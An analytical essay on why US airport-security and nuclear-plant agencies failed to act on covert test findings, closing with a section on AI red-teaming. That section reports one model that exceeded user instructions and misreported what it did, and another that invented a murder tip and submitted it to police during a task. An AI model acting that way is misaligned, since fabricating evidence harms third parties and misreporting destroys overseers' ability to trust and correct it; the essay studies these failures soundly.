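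The FAA last updated the Common Strategy, its hijacking training for crews, in 1997 and kept the assumption that hijackers wanted to live. Cost and industry resistance explain little of this. Changing the training would have been cheap compared with buying hundreds of scanners, and there is no sign that the FAA proposed a change and the airlines blocked it. The "failure of imagination" diagnosis is therefore strongest on crew training and much weaker on the faults that the Red Team reported.

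| Part of the FAA's record | What officials knew before the attacks | Diagnosis that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners kept missing guns and bombs | Tests had shown it for years | Policy |
| Nobody tracked whether airlines made corrections | Headquarters had the test reports and the airlines' replies | Management |
| Airlines did not search selectees' hand luggage | The FAA's own alert plan called for it | Policy and management |
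| The no-fly list had 12 names | The State Department had a far longer watchlist | Management |
| There were 33 air marshals, none assigned to domestic flights | The number, and that hijackings continued abroad | Capabilities and policy |
| Passengers could carry short knives | The FAA had listed them as a weakness in 1994 | Policy, with some lack of imagination |
| Crews learned to cooperate with all hijackers | FAA analysts had named suicide hijacking but thought it unlikely | Imagination |

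## What two other covert testing programmes did with their findings

If bad management at one agency explains why so little came of the Red Team's findings, other agencies should have done better with similar tests. The TSA inherited the screeners and the covert testing, and knew what investigators had found wrong with the old programme. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear power plants, had no connection with airports but held mock terrorist attacks on the plants during the same years the Red Team was working.

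### What the TSA promised

In 2002 the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General asked the TSA to write detailed procedures for covert tests, to use the results to improve training and equipment, and to tell testers what came of their work. Admiral Loy's reply of February 2003 went further in some respects, describing immediate feedback to screeners and their supervisors as well as a tracking system and a database of trends. Kaplan thought the reply covered everything except the test procedures, which Loy had not clearly promised.

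Dzakovic told the U.S. Office of Special Counsel that the TSA was using an "audit" model of testing instead of an "adversary" model, and that its methods did not resemble a terrorist's closely enough. He conceded the agency was "doing well" at circulating results but doubted it had the means to make sure anyone fixed the problems.

His complaint about the methods is hard to judge because the government withheld most details of the tests. The TSA's inspectors later said they had started with the Red Team's test methods and made them harder. Later audits confirmed his doubt about repairs.

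### 43 recommendations

GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008) reports that the TSA's Office of Inspection ran more than 20,000 covert tests in the programme's first five years, from September 2002 to June 2007, at every commercial airport the agency regulated. Individual screeners' mistakes got a quick response. Once testing at an airport was over, the team showed the screeners the objects it had used, and the law required anyone who had failed to retrain before returning to the same task.

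Problems with training or procedures took longer, because the inspectors could only recommend changes to the Office of Security Operations, which ran the checkpoints. They made 43 recommendations between March 2003 and June 2007. The operations office acted on 25. On the other 18, it either did nothing or took action not clearly connected to the recommendation. It had not systematically monitored the recommendations until GAO asked about them, several years after Loy described his tracking system. In the 25 cases where it acted, neither office ran follow-up tests, so nobody knew how many of the changes had worked.

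The operations office may have been right to reject some of the 18 recommendations. GAO accepted that not all would be feasible, and the Department of Homeland Security, which the TSA had joined in 2003, replied that covert tests were only one of many sources of information it used. But the office did not systematically record its reasons, so outsiders could not tell whether it had considered and rejected a recommendation or neglected it.

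The inspectors also made no recommendations about equipment. If a screener missed a bomb in a checked bag because the machine was not working properly, the inspectors counted the test as invalid, much like the Red Team's "non-tests".

GAO asked the TSA to track the recommendations and check whether its fixes worked. The TSA reported setting up a database and issuing a directive, and GAO relied on the agency's description to close all five of its own recommendations as implemented.

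### Nine vulnerabilities

In 2015 the TSA reviewed how it handled vulnerabilities and concluded that its methods were scattered across the agency and that it did not hold anyone sufficiently accountable. The inspectors also lacked the authority to make other offices help. The agency set up the Security Vulnerability Management Process, in which a central office would find an "owner" for each serious weakness and oversee the work until the TSA formally closed the case.

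By September 2018 the inspectors had submitted nine vulnerabilities, and GAO found that the process had not formally resolved any of them. The TSA had closed one case after two years because the office concerned had changed its policy. Three of the other eight had waited four, five and seven months for an owner, and were not assigned one until that September.

The count is meaningful because many of the cases were not new. The eight open cases had been waiting for a combined 108 months, and the closed one had taken about 24, for a total of 11 years. If the TSA closed cases at a steady rate, the best estimate of the average time to close one would be 11 years. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single closure. At the 95 percent level, the figures are also consistent with an average as short as 2.3 years, which would still be a long time for a known weakness in airport security.

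The TSA had done more than the number of formally closed cases suggests, because it had taken interim steps on some of the open ones. For example, after inspectors found that explosives specialists were using screening equipment incorrectly to clear passengers, the inspectors helped write temporary guidance for airports. Only three of the nine vulnerabilities directly concerned the screening of passengers or checked bags. Officials also said that some fixes needed new technology, and that changes of leadership and staff had each held up a case for more than two years. But such changes are routine in agencies, and the process had no deadlines and no procedure for stalled cases.

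The TSA also had the FAA's old problem with local tests. Screeners detected more when airport staff ran the covert tests than when headquarters staff did. At the FAA, easier bags explained much of the gap between the field offices' results and the Red Team's, but the TSA's two groups were supposed to run identical tests. Screeners may have known when the local tests were happening. GAO reported in June 2019 that the test coordinator stood at the checkpoint at some airports. The TSA later decided that neither set of results was reliable enough for national analysis, and in March 2020 it introduced a new programme with specially trained teams.

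By June 2019, the planned repairs had closed none of the nine vulnerabilities. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives that year, the chair asked why auditors' warnings had been "languishing for years". By then the TSA was rewriting its rules. Managers now had 60 days to name an owner and set out a plan. A senior executive would sponsor each case, and any case that missed its deadlines would go to a group that included the head of the agency.

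By June 2026, GAO listed all nine of its 2019 recommendations as implemented. This shows that the TSA adopted better rules, but GAO's notes do not record how many vulnerabilities the TSA has resolved since. The earlier audit is a reason for caution, because GAO had also accepted the TSA's previous tracking system, and in 2015 the TSA itself found its tracking inadequate. The new rules are at least easier to check, since they require a named owner by a fixed date.

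### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The NRC began its Operational Safeguards Response Evaluations in 1991. Each nuclear plant had to be able to defend itself against a "design basis threat", the NRC's description of the attackers the plant should expect. NRC staff and contractors with counter-terrorism experience looked for the plant's weakest points and helped plan attacks on them. A mock force then tried to get past the plant's guards to equipment whose loss could stop the cooling of the reactor core. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) compares the exercises to a sophisticated form of laser tag. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and has long criticised the NRC's security rules.

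Plants knew the mock attacks were coming, whereas the Red Team's tests were a surprise. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Drops Anti-Terrorist Tests at Nuclear Plants* (1998), a plant could spend between $140,000 and $800,000 preparing for one. To do well, plants used on average 80 percent more people than their security plans called for. This preparation made a failure more worrying, and a pass less reassuring, than in a surprise test.

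In a letter to Congressman Edward Markey, the NRC (1999) reported that its teams had visited 57 sites by 1998 and found weaknesses at 27, or 47 percent. They had not yet tested 11 plants. The overall share would have been between 40 and 56 percent, depending on how many of those plants had weaknesses.

Lyman writes that at all 27 sites the mock attackers achieved their goal of causing a meltdown. But Shirley Ann Jackson, who chaired the NRC and signed the letter, wrote that only some of the weaknesses involved attackers reaching vital equipment, and that the exercises did not account for what operators might do afterwards to save the reactor. The 47 percent is therefore better read as the share of plants with a significant weakness than as the share that would have melted down.

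They also disagree about who played the attackers. Lyman says the NRC supplied them, while Jackson told Markey that the plants staffed both sides and that the NRC and its contractor only observed. Her account is better evidence, because it was a formal correction to Congress while the programme was still running. If she was right, the attackers may not have tried as hard against their own plants as real terrorists would, which makes the results look worse for the plants.

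### Compliant plants that failed

The NRC issued no notices of violation over these weaknesses, because it judged that the plants were following their approved security plans. The NRC's *Ad-Hoc Review Panel Report on the Differing Professional View* explains that the regulations required a plant to be able to repel the design basis threat but also listed specific measures that its plan had to include, and that the NRC's enforcement guidance made the plan the only basis for penalties. A plant that had every fence and guard its plan called for was therefore compliant, even if a mock force had just reached the reactor's cooling equipment.

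Operators still made repairs, and Jackson told Markey that they had corrected every weakness, a much better record than the FAA's. But the repairs were mostly voluntary, and a member of the NRC's security staff told the panel that some operators had dropped the extra measures after their test. Both accounts could be true if an operator fixed a weakness and later cut the extra guards. David Orrik, the security specialist who led the test team, wrote that plant security managers had told him they could not justify some of their continuing work without the prospect of a return visit. At the programme's pace, a plant would have waited about eight years for one.

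The NRC had known about the gap in its rules since at least 1987, when an internal audit identified it. By 1996, all four of its regional offices were asking for changes. The agency already required certain exercises at some nuclear fuel facilities, so it had a model to copy.

### The cancellation in 1998

The NRC ended the mock attacks in September 1998. The office that regulated reactors had proposed the cut during budget planning, and senior managers had approved it. The commissioners then voted for the whole budget without anyone pointing out this cut to them. According to the Los Angeles Times, Orrik had a team of three and $90,000 a year.

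Jackson attributed the decision to the agency's shrinking resources and its aim of reducing unnecessary burdens on plant operators. Some operators had complained about the cost and questioned whether the NRC had the authority to run the exercises, but the security manager at the San Onofre plant in California called the programme "excellent" and said his company had never complained about the cost. Three NRC security specialists in Texas accused the agency of putting industry profits ahead of public safety.

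Orrik objected through a formal NRC procedure for staff who disagreed with a decision. An index released by the NRC (2024) dates his objection to 7 August 1998, and colleagues filed another objection two weeks later. Eleven inspection officials eventually objected in writing. The panel that reviewed their case agreed that plants could meet their security plans without being able to defend themselves, and wanted the NRC to resolve this as soon as possible. But it recommended stopping the mock attacks in the meantime, because the improvements they prompted might amount to new requirements that the agency had not properly justified. This had some legal logic, but it would have stopped the tests that exposed the problem before anyone had fixed the rules.

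The Los Angeles Times reported the cancellation on 3 November. The next day Markey wrote to Jackson, and the NRC publicly called the press reports misleading because its ordinary inspections were continuing. On 10 November, according to the NRC (1998), Jackson ordered staff to restart the programme at once, beginning with the 11 plants it had not yet tested. The announcement mentioned internal briefings and discussions, but the timing suggests that publicity led to the restart after three months of internal dissent had failed to do so.

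The dispute then moved to what should replace the programme. An NRC task force proposed that plants run their own drills every quarter and larger exercises every two years, with the agency watching. Jackson argued that guards would get far more practice this way. In February 1999 Orrik filed another dissent, calling the proposals "weak and noncommittal". The San Onofre manager's experience suggests that both were partly right. His plant regularly ran its own drills, but he compared them to practice sessions and the NRC's exercise to "the big game".

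According to Lyman, the NRC was about to adopt the industry's approach when the attacks of 11 September made that politically impossible. In 2005 Congress required the NRC to run mock attacks every three years. Lyman says plants have done much better since, although 5 to 10 percent still fail each year. Regular retesting may have helped, but so may the stricter security rules that followed the attacks.

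In April 2026 the NRC commissioners decided that the agency should stop conducting its own exercises after the current round of inspections and instead observe a single exercise run by each plant. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC-led drills will end by 2028. Lyman doubts that the 2005 law allows the change.

### The three programmes compared

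| | FAA Red Team, 1990–2001 | TSA covert tests, from 2002 | NRC mock attacks, 1991–98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owned the repair? | The airline, with field offices meant to follow up | Sometimes nobody for months; since 2019, a named owner within 60 days | The plant's operator |
| Was the fault tracked? | No | Not systematically before 2008; through a central process since 2015 | The NRC reported that all were corrected, but some fixes later lapsed |
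| Did a retest follow? | Rarely | Not in the cases GAO reviewed in 2008; "in some cases" by 2019 | Not routinely; about eight years between tests |
| Who could force action? | Nobody, on a Red Team result alone | The head of the TSA | The NRC, but only if a plant broke its security plan |

Like the FAA, the NRC found that it could not base penalties on its most realistic tests. The TSA also lost track of its testers' recommendations, even though it employed the screeners and could give them orders. However, all three programmes are well documented partly because somebody complained about them, so they do not show how common such failures are.

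The nuclear plants probably made repairs more readily because one company controlled each plant's guards, fences and budget, whereas fixing an airport checkpoint required an airline, its contractor and the FAA to act. Of the three agencies, only the TSA had to respond to every failed test, and the law required more training for the screener even when the procedures were at fault.

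## Explanations for why organisations discount adversarial tests

The FAA, the TSA and the NRC all ran realistic tests and all struggled to act on the results, so one badly run office in Washington cannot be the whole explanation. Researchers who study organisations have proposed several others, and more than one may be right. Max Bazerman, a Harvard professor who studies decision-making and has often used the September 11 attacks as an example, warns in *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* that people tend to settle on a single cause for any event, and that fixing that cause leaves the others in place. Distinguishing the explanations is still useful because they call for different remedies and would leave different evidence in the FAA's record.

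### Objections to the test itself

People who fail a test often reject it, perhaps sincerely. Bazerman uses the term egocentrism for judging blame and credit in one's own favour. Each side honestly believes it should carry less of the burden than a neutral adviser would assign it. An airline whose screeners missed a well-hidden bomb could honestly believe that nobody would have found it. If egocentrism were the main reason for the FAA's inaction, we would expect its managers to have disputed the Red Team's results or treated them as meaningless.

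The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General explained that the FAA objected to using the results for fines because it considered this unfair to the airlines. But managers ordered the Frankfurt tests and the nationwide checkpoint tests for their own purposes, according to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel. This suggests that they did not think the results were meaningless.

The FAA relied on the harder test's results when it wanted money but not when it could have fined airlines, which looks self-serving. Fairness could explain this difference, because a budget request needs only good evidence, while a fine also needs a standard that the airline knew in advance. But it does not explain why, in eleven years, the FAA never made the harder test that standard.

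### Working towards the easier test

In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton described what sociologists call goal displacement, in which officials can come to treat following a rule as an end in itself rather than a means to its original purpose. In airport security, this would mean that screening companies worked to pass the FAA's standard test and lost sight of finding bombs. Their scores on that test should then have stayed the same or improved while their scores on unfamiliar tests stayed low.

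The gap between the field offices' results and the Red Team's is consistent with companies training for the standard test, but it would have existed anyway because a cluttered bag is harder to search. The trend is more informative. In fiscal year 1999 screeners got worse at finding both standard objects and improvised devices, which we would not expect if companies were training hard for the standard test. Turnover was so high that many screeners may not have stayed long enough to learn even the standard test.

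Better evidence of goal displacement comes from the paperwork. Mead told the 9/11 Commission that in October 2000 one of the country's largest private security companies pleaded guilty to a felony for falsifying criminal history checks and screeners' qualification records at a major airport. The company paid more than $1 million in fines and restitution, and Mead said the case was not isolated. An inspector who looked only at the files would have found that the company met the rules. Greed may explain the fraud better than confusion about goals does, but the fraud was worth committing only because the company expected the FAA to check the records more closely than it checked the screeners themselves.

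The FAA's combined detection rate for 1999 was similarly misleading, since it rose only because more of the tests were easy. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Not to Red Team*, Micah Zenko, who has written a book on red teams, criticised the TSA's later testing on related grounds, arguing that tests should be independent, unannounced and similar to what a real adversary would do. The FAA's standard test did not resemble a real attack, so a good score could reassure managers even though it was weak evidence of security.

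### When failure becomes normal

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights. Each time, the shuttle had returned safely, and the engineers analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and expected similar damage on the next flight. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The engineers mostly followed NASA's procedures and sincerely thought they had the risk under control.

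If something similar happened at the FAA, test results that once caused alarm should later have caused little, and officials should have cited the lack of disasters as a reason for calm. Both happened to some extent. In 1978 the FAA and the airlines called a miss rate of 13 percent "significant and alarming". Twenty years later, by Dzakovic's account, most checkpoints missed at least 85 percent of the Red Team's weapons, and headquarters responded with letters of correction. The comparison is imperfect because the later tests were much harder. In 2003 Mead said that for years the system had "a lot of weaknesses that a lot of people knew about", and that tolerance for them should be very low.

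However, NASA's engineers examined the damaged seals and argued, wrongly, that the shuttle was safe to fly. No one has found a comparable FAA argument for accepting a checkpoint that missed most bombs. The agency's managers seem to have got used to the failures without formally deciding they were acceptable.

*IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* (Schneier, 2016) applies the idea to computer security, and a reader commented that promotion can make the problem worse. People who ignore rules and get things done tend to be promoted, while those who ignore rules and fail badly are not, so senior managers are likely to have broken rules without coming to harm. This is only a reader's suggestion, and nobody has shown that it happened at the FAA, but when attacks are rare, a manager can easily ignore warnings without consequence. If successful attacks came once in 20 years on average,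 someone who ran CAS for seven years, as Flynn did, could ignore every finding and still have a 70 percent chance of leaving before one occurred.

### Nine billion passengers

James May, the president of the Air Transport Association, relied on the same kind of record when he testified to the 9/11 Commission. He said that from 1990 until the attacks, airlines had checked about nine billion passengers on 50 million flights "without incident". He accepted there was reason to think the system had been less effective than the industry would have liked, but he thought it had done what it was intended to do overall. He said the last hijacking of a US airline had been in 1991, so the record covered about ten years without one.

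To see how much ten quiet years can show, let *λ* be the average number of serious attempts a year, *d* the fraction that security stops, and *T* the number of years. If attempts come at random, the probability that none succeeds is

e^(−*λ*(1 − *d*)*T*)

If attempts come once in 20 years on average (*λ* = 0.05), the probability of ten quiet years is e^(−0.5), or 61 percent, with no effective defence and 100 percent with a perfect one. The quiet record therefore favours a perfect defence over a useless one by only about 1.6 to 1. Someone who thought the two equally likely in 1991 should have put the chance of a perfect defence at 62 percent by 2001.

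The formula depends on how many attackers would have tried, not on the nine billion passengers. Almost none of those passengers wanted to attack an aircraft, so letting them through did not test the defence. If there had been one attempt a year, ten years without a successful attack would have favoured the perfect defence by about 22,000 to 1.

May's record is therefore better evidence that checkpoints worked against some kinds of attacker than against others. Garvey reminded the commissioners that in the 1960s hijackers had diverted "one after another to Cuba". Such people might well have tried every year if nobody had been checking for guns, so the long quiet period suggests that checkpoints stopped or deterred them. But a skilled terrorist group might try only once in a generation, so the same period is very weak evidence of whether a checkpoint would stop it.

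A realistic test is much more informative than years without a successful attack. For example, one checkpoint might catch 80 percent of hidden bombs and another 10 percent. If someone tries to get a bomb through once every 20 years on average, ten years without a successful attempt are 1.4 times as likely at the better checkpoint. A missed test bomb is 4.5 times as likely at the worse one, which misses 90 percent of bombs rather than 20 percent. It would take about 43 years without a successful attempt to offset that one miss.

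An airline could reply that the Red Team's bombs were harder to find than a real terrorist's would be. If each checkpoint found test bombs only half as often as real ones, the better checkpoint would catch 40 percent of them and the worse one 5 percent. A miss would then be about 1.6 times as likely at the worse checkpoint. That is still slightly stronger evidence than the ten years without an attack, and the Red Team reported many misses.

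### Warnings in different places

In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the British sociologist Barry Turner argued that disasters usually follow a long "incubation period", in which events that contradict an organisation's beliefs build up while people overlook or misread them. Different offices hold different pieces of the information, a more familiar problem takes up everyone's attention, and experts dismiss complaints from outsiders. Turner drew on official inquiries into a series of British accidents, including the Aberfan disaster of 1966, when a heap of colliery waste slid onto a Welsh village and its school and killed 144 people, years after local officials had complained about the danger.

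At the FAA, different offices held the test results, the airlines' replies and the analysis of suicide hijackings. Outsiders' complaints tended to end up back with the agency. Bombs were the more familiar problem, and Garvey said that on 10 September 2001 the FAA still considered them the most dangerous threat to aircraft.

Secrecy also prevented people from putting the relevant information together. Dzakovic told the Commission that it was dangerous when "secrecy sustains vulnerability to terrorism". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the point is fair, because an outsider who knew about suicide attacks could not look up the detection rate for guns.

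The Red Team shared some of the agency's assumptions. Commission member Jamie Gorelick asked Dzakovic whether the team or anyone else in FAA security had gone to the intelligence agencies to help imagine the next threat. He said no, because there were basically two threats, hijackings and bombings, and protecting aircraft from them did not take much imagination.

Turner's account of scattered information fits the hijackers' plan better than it fits the state of the checkpoints. Nobody had put together the knives, the crews' training and the possibility of suicide. But a missed bomb was easy to interpret, and GAO had told Congress about poor screening since the 1980s. By the time the Red Team wrote its reports, officials did not need to combine clues to learn that screeners missed weapons. They did need to know whether a particular fault still existed, and that information was scattered.

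### Certain costs and invisible benefits

In *Predictable Surprises* (2004), Bazerman and Michael Watkins proposed a theory of events that catch an organisation off guard although its leaders had all the information they needed to anticipate them. The 9/11 attacks were one of their main examples. Bazerman concedes that nobody knew, and perhaps nobody could have known, that terrorists would use four aircraft against New York and Washington. But he argues that the government knew of dangerous gaps in airline security that attackers could exploit in various ways.

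Part of the theory is psychological. People give too much weight to immediate drawbacks, and they worry less about dangers they have never experienced or seen vividly. They would also rather allow harm by doing nothing than cause a smaller harm themselves. Bazerman cites an experiment by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron about a disease that would kill 10 children in 10,000. Many participants refused a vaccine that would itself kill fewer, even when refusing meant five more deaths. Similarly, a security official who orders more searches is responsible for the missed flights, while an attack the searches might have prevented is the terrorists' fault.

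The official also gets little credit for success. Garvey told the Commission that success in aviation security is hard to measure because it is "the absence of failure". Bazerman similarly argues that leaders are unlikely to be rewarded for avoiding a disaster that the public never knew was possible.

If the theory is right, disasters should have changed the rules far more than test results did. Mead's history of airport security shows this pattern. The government introduced checkpoints after the hijackings of the late 1960s and 1970s. In 1987, a man who had lost his airline job got around screening, from which employees were exempt, and brought a gun aboard a Pacific Southwest Airlines flight. He shot his supervisor and the pilots, causing a crash, and the government then strengthened airport access controls. It tightened baggage checks after Pan Am 103. Nothing the Red Team found in the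 1990s led to a change on that scale.

Officials may also have overestimated the immediate disruption that tighter security would cause. Mead recalled that airlines had said for years that matching bags to passengers on domestic flights would bring the system to a standstill. By May 2003 they were doing it, and he observed that the system still seemed to be working. The prediction was evidently too gloomy, although matching was easier by then because fewer people were flying.

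The main problem with the theory is that it is easy to apply after a disaster. Governments know of many weaknesses that never lead to one, and an account built from disasters leaves those out. A fairer test would list the weaknesses that officials knew about in, say, 1995 and count those that terrorists later exploited. Bazerman also writes that sealing every cockpit door, for about $1 billion, would have prevented the attacks. That claim is too strong, because crews had learned to cooperate with hijackers and might have opened the doors.

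Bazerman and Watkins distinguish between recognising a threat, giving it priority and mobilising resources against it. Bazerman thinks the Clinton administration recognised the threat to aviation but did not give it priority, and that the Bush administration failed to recognise it. For some measures, the FAA failed at a later stage. It recognised that screeners were poorly trained and gave the problem enough priority to start writing a rule, but had not finished the rule after more than four years. In the Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014), Bazerman asked whether people who miss a problem fail to notice it or notice and fail to act, and said the answer was "often somewhere in the middle".

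### The airlines' influence

Bazerman and Watkins include politics in their theory, and some critics of the FAA think politics explains most of the delay. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation tends to serve the industry it regulates, because a few companies with a lot at stake will organise, while millions of customers who each have little at stake will not. In *Airline Insecurity*, Yeoman (2002) reported that the nine largest US airlines and their association typically spent more than $15 million a year lobbying Congress, the FAA and other parts of the government. Senator Peter Fitzgerald of Illinois told Yeoman that in three years he had not seen anything the airlines favoured fail or anything they opposed pass.

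ASIS International's *9/11 and the Future of Transportation Security* (2007), a review of a book by R. William Johnstone, reports that Johnstone wrote that security was not among the top ten priorities of the civil aviation system, and that airlines resisted anything that cost them money or delayed their passengers. Commissioner John Lehman asked May about heavy lobbying in the 1990s. May had been in his job for less than four months and had no first-hand knowledge, but he said he would not be surprised to find that the association had worked for rules that were "as cost effective as they could be".

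The lobbying money was spent on every issue the airlines cared about, and Fitzgerald was giving an impression rather than a count. Influence still explains some outcomes well, such as the five-year limit on background checks. It explains less well why the FAA did not change its crew training, or why it was late with a certification rule that the airlines' association supported in principle.

Airlines could also benefit without lobbying, because an honest analyst who counted only what could be measured would have tended to favour the industry. Garvey told the Commission that the FAA had pulled the certification rule back a couple of times because it did not pass the cost-benefit analysis. The cost to the airlines was fairly easy to estimate. The benefit depended on what Mead called "speculative terrorist attacks", and he thought it very hard to put a number on the lives that better screeners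 would save.

### A missing sponsor

Zenko's book *Red Team* (2015) examines the problem from the testers' side and includes the FAA unit as a case. At the book's launch, recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*, he described three of his six best practices: the boss must support the team, the organisation must be willing to hear bad news and act on it, and the team must keep the right distance from the people it tests. Nobody listens to a team that is too distant, while one that is too close adopts the thinking of the people it tests.

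The FAA took some action on the red team's findings, but two accounts of the case overstate its inaction. Zenko called the case the most heartbreaking story in his book, and said the team had tested properly and reported to the right people but nothing was done. Craghill, a Royal Air Force officer, repeats in the review *Red Team* that the airlines and the FAA's leaders consistently ignored the findings.

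The theory fits better if we consider what the sponsors wanted. Flynn and his colleagues were willing to sponsor results that supported buying equipment. No senior manager seems to have taken the same interest in whether an airline had fixed a particular checkpoint, and the Red Team had no power to force anyone to fix it.

Zenko also said that people in hierarchies sometimes keep quiet because they fear retaliation, but more often because they think speaking up is pointless. The lack of feedback to the Red Team would have encouraged that belief, even among agents whose reports had led to some action.

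Zenko's evidence has an obvious bias. *Five Things Every Leader Should Know About Red Teaming* (Zenko, 2025) says the book drew on more than 100 practitioners, and testers whose advice was not acted on will tend to blame their bosses. Dzakovic's own remedy was a red team fully independent of the TSA. Independence would protect testers from pressure, but it would not give them a sponsor. GAO and the Inspector General's office were both independent of the FAA, and the weaknesses they reported also lasted for years.

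### Good reasons to discount a finding

Managers are sometimes right not to act on a test, partly because a determined tester can nearly always get in. Zenko said that the people he met who break into buildings and computer networks for a living "never fail". If that is true, a manager learns almost nothing from a break-in alone, because the testers would have got into a well-defended building too. For example, if a building has 20 possible ways in and the defences at each stop 90 percent of attempts, a tester who tries them all has an 88 percent chance of getting in.

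How often a red team gets in, and how much skill and time that takes, is more useful to know than the mere fact that it got in. Zenko mentioned a later round of tests in which government agents smuggled fake explosives and guns past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The Frankfurt tests also produced a rate, and hiding a bomb in an ordinary full suitcase did not take exceptional skill.

Dzakovic told the Commission that he had a tape of 20 or 25 news reports from around the country in which television crews got past airport security almost every time. He said reporters "are not the best terrorists in the world". Like the Logan broadcast, the tape cannot show a true failure rate, but it suggests that getting through took no special training. Red Team agents' one real advantage over most attackers was their inside knowledge of the screening rules.

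Limited budgets are another good reason to discount a test result. Suppose an airport's staff doors let through 68 percent of attempts, the rate in the Inspector General's first access tests. If the airport had raised detection at its checkpoints from 10 to 80 percent, attackers who knew about the doors could have used those instead, so the chance of stopping them would have risen only from 10 to 32 percent. A manager could reasonably have delayed some checkpoint spending until the doors improved, provided that somebody was working on the doors.

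Officials also receive far more warnings than they can follow up. Garvey said the FAA sometimes got 300 messages in a day. *Permanent Emergency*, a Cato Institute review of a memoir by former TSA head Kip Hawley, says the FBI reportedly sifts through more than 5,000 threats a day. Spending an hour on each would take 625 people working eight-hour days. The reviewer thinks officials now imagine too many threats rather than too few.

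The Red Team had only four to eight people and cannot have produced very many reports, so the number of warnings does little to excuse the managers who received them. Headquarters had time to write to the airlines about the faults the team found, so it could presumably have kept a list of the replies.

### Accepting a risk or neglecting it

No airport can be completely secure, so someone has to decide which weaknesses to accept, and a known weakness is not proof of neglect. In *Plugging the airport security gaps* (Los Angeles Times, 2011), Hawley described security as risk management and wrote that officials had chosen to take the least possible risk at checkpoints, a little more in maintenance areas, and more still in public areas.

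Accepting a risk differs from neglecting it because someone has made a decision. When officials accept a risk for good reason, someone with the authority to do so knows the test result, compares the danger with the cost of a repair, records a reason that later evidence could contradict, and sets a date to review the decision. Neglect leaves the same weakness at the checkpoint but no such record. If managers would have done the same thing had the test gone well, the result played no part in their decision.

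Accepting a risk sensibly also requires a fair idea of the costs, and the airlines' figures were surprisingly imprecise. Estimates of what they had spent on security before the attacks ranged from $300 million to $1 billion. May explained that the higher figure had started almost as an offhand comment by an airline executive, and that a closer analysis put the total between $300 million and $500 million.

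By these standards, the FAA's decisions varied a good deal.

| What the FAA did | Reason on record | How well the reason held up |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a complete ban on knives in 1993 | False alarms would cause congestion | The cost was real, but the FAA listed short knives as a weakness in 1994 and kept the rule |
| Dropped searches of selectees' hand luggage in 1997 | Delays, fear of discrimination and trust in checkpoints | The Red Team's results undermined the trust in checkpoints, and no review is known |
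| Did not fine airlines for failing realistic tests | Contractors did not know the criteria | Good for any single fine, but the FAA could have proposed new criteria |
| Did not track whether airlines fixed their faults | None known | There was no reason to test |

The decision on knives comes closest to reasoned acceptance of risk, since officials considered a specific change and rejected it because of a specific drawback. Failing to track repairs was neglect, because managers who did not know whether an airline had fixed a faulty checkpoint could not have weighed the risk it posed against the cost of fixing it.

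## What the case suggests about acting on AI red-team findings

Companies that build AI models also must decide which faults to accept and which to repair, and much of their evidence comes from red-teaming. Red-teaming a model means trying to make it do things its developer does not want. A tester may write prompts to get it to help with a crime, or give it a realistic job with an opportunity to cheat, deceive someone or exceed its permissions. Tests with realistic jobs matter more now that many models work as agents, which use tools such as web browsers and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

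Developers do much of this testing themselves before they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for two of its Claude models lists tests of how the models handled forbidden requests, whether they took dishonest shortcuts, how safely they used a computer, and whether they acted as the company intended (alignment). Outside testers include the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the non-profit METR.

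*Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. The FAA's experience at Frankfurt suggests that better measurements help only if somebody follows up on them.

### A cancelled release

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September because of its own tests. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the company saw high levels of deception.

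The concerns about the model came from researchers who tested it inside OpenAI, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Those concerns evidently reached someone who could stop the release. The FAA Red Team's reports also reached headquarters, but managers there thought they could not even fine an airline based on one.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a bad test result can lead a developer to give up something it wants. It is weaker evidence that developers fix the faults that tests reveal, because withholding a model removes a danger without correcting the fault. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Giving that model the tests GPT-6.1 Astra had failed, along with new ones of the same kind, would be the closest equivalent of retesting a failed airport checkpoint.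 The cancellation also did not affect GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released that September, so it made customers safer only to the extent that GPT-6.1 Astra would have behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 another company's model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, invented a tip about an unsolved murder and submitted it through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked it to think up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had told the model never to log in, create accounts or make purchases, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The rules had a gap, like the one that let short knives through checkpoints, but a rule about forms would have been unnecessary if the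 model had refused to make up evidence.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. The website had marked it as spam, so no detective wasted time on it, but the police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic presumably had a record of the run all along, but somebody still had to look at it, as with the airlines' replies in the FAA's files.

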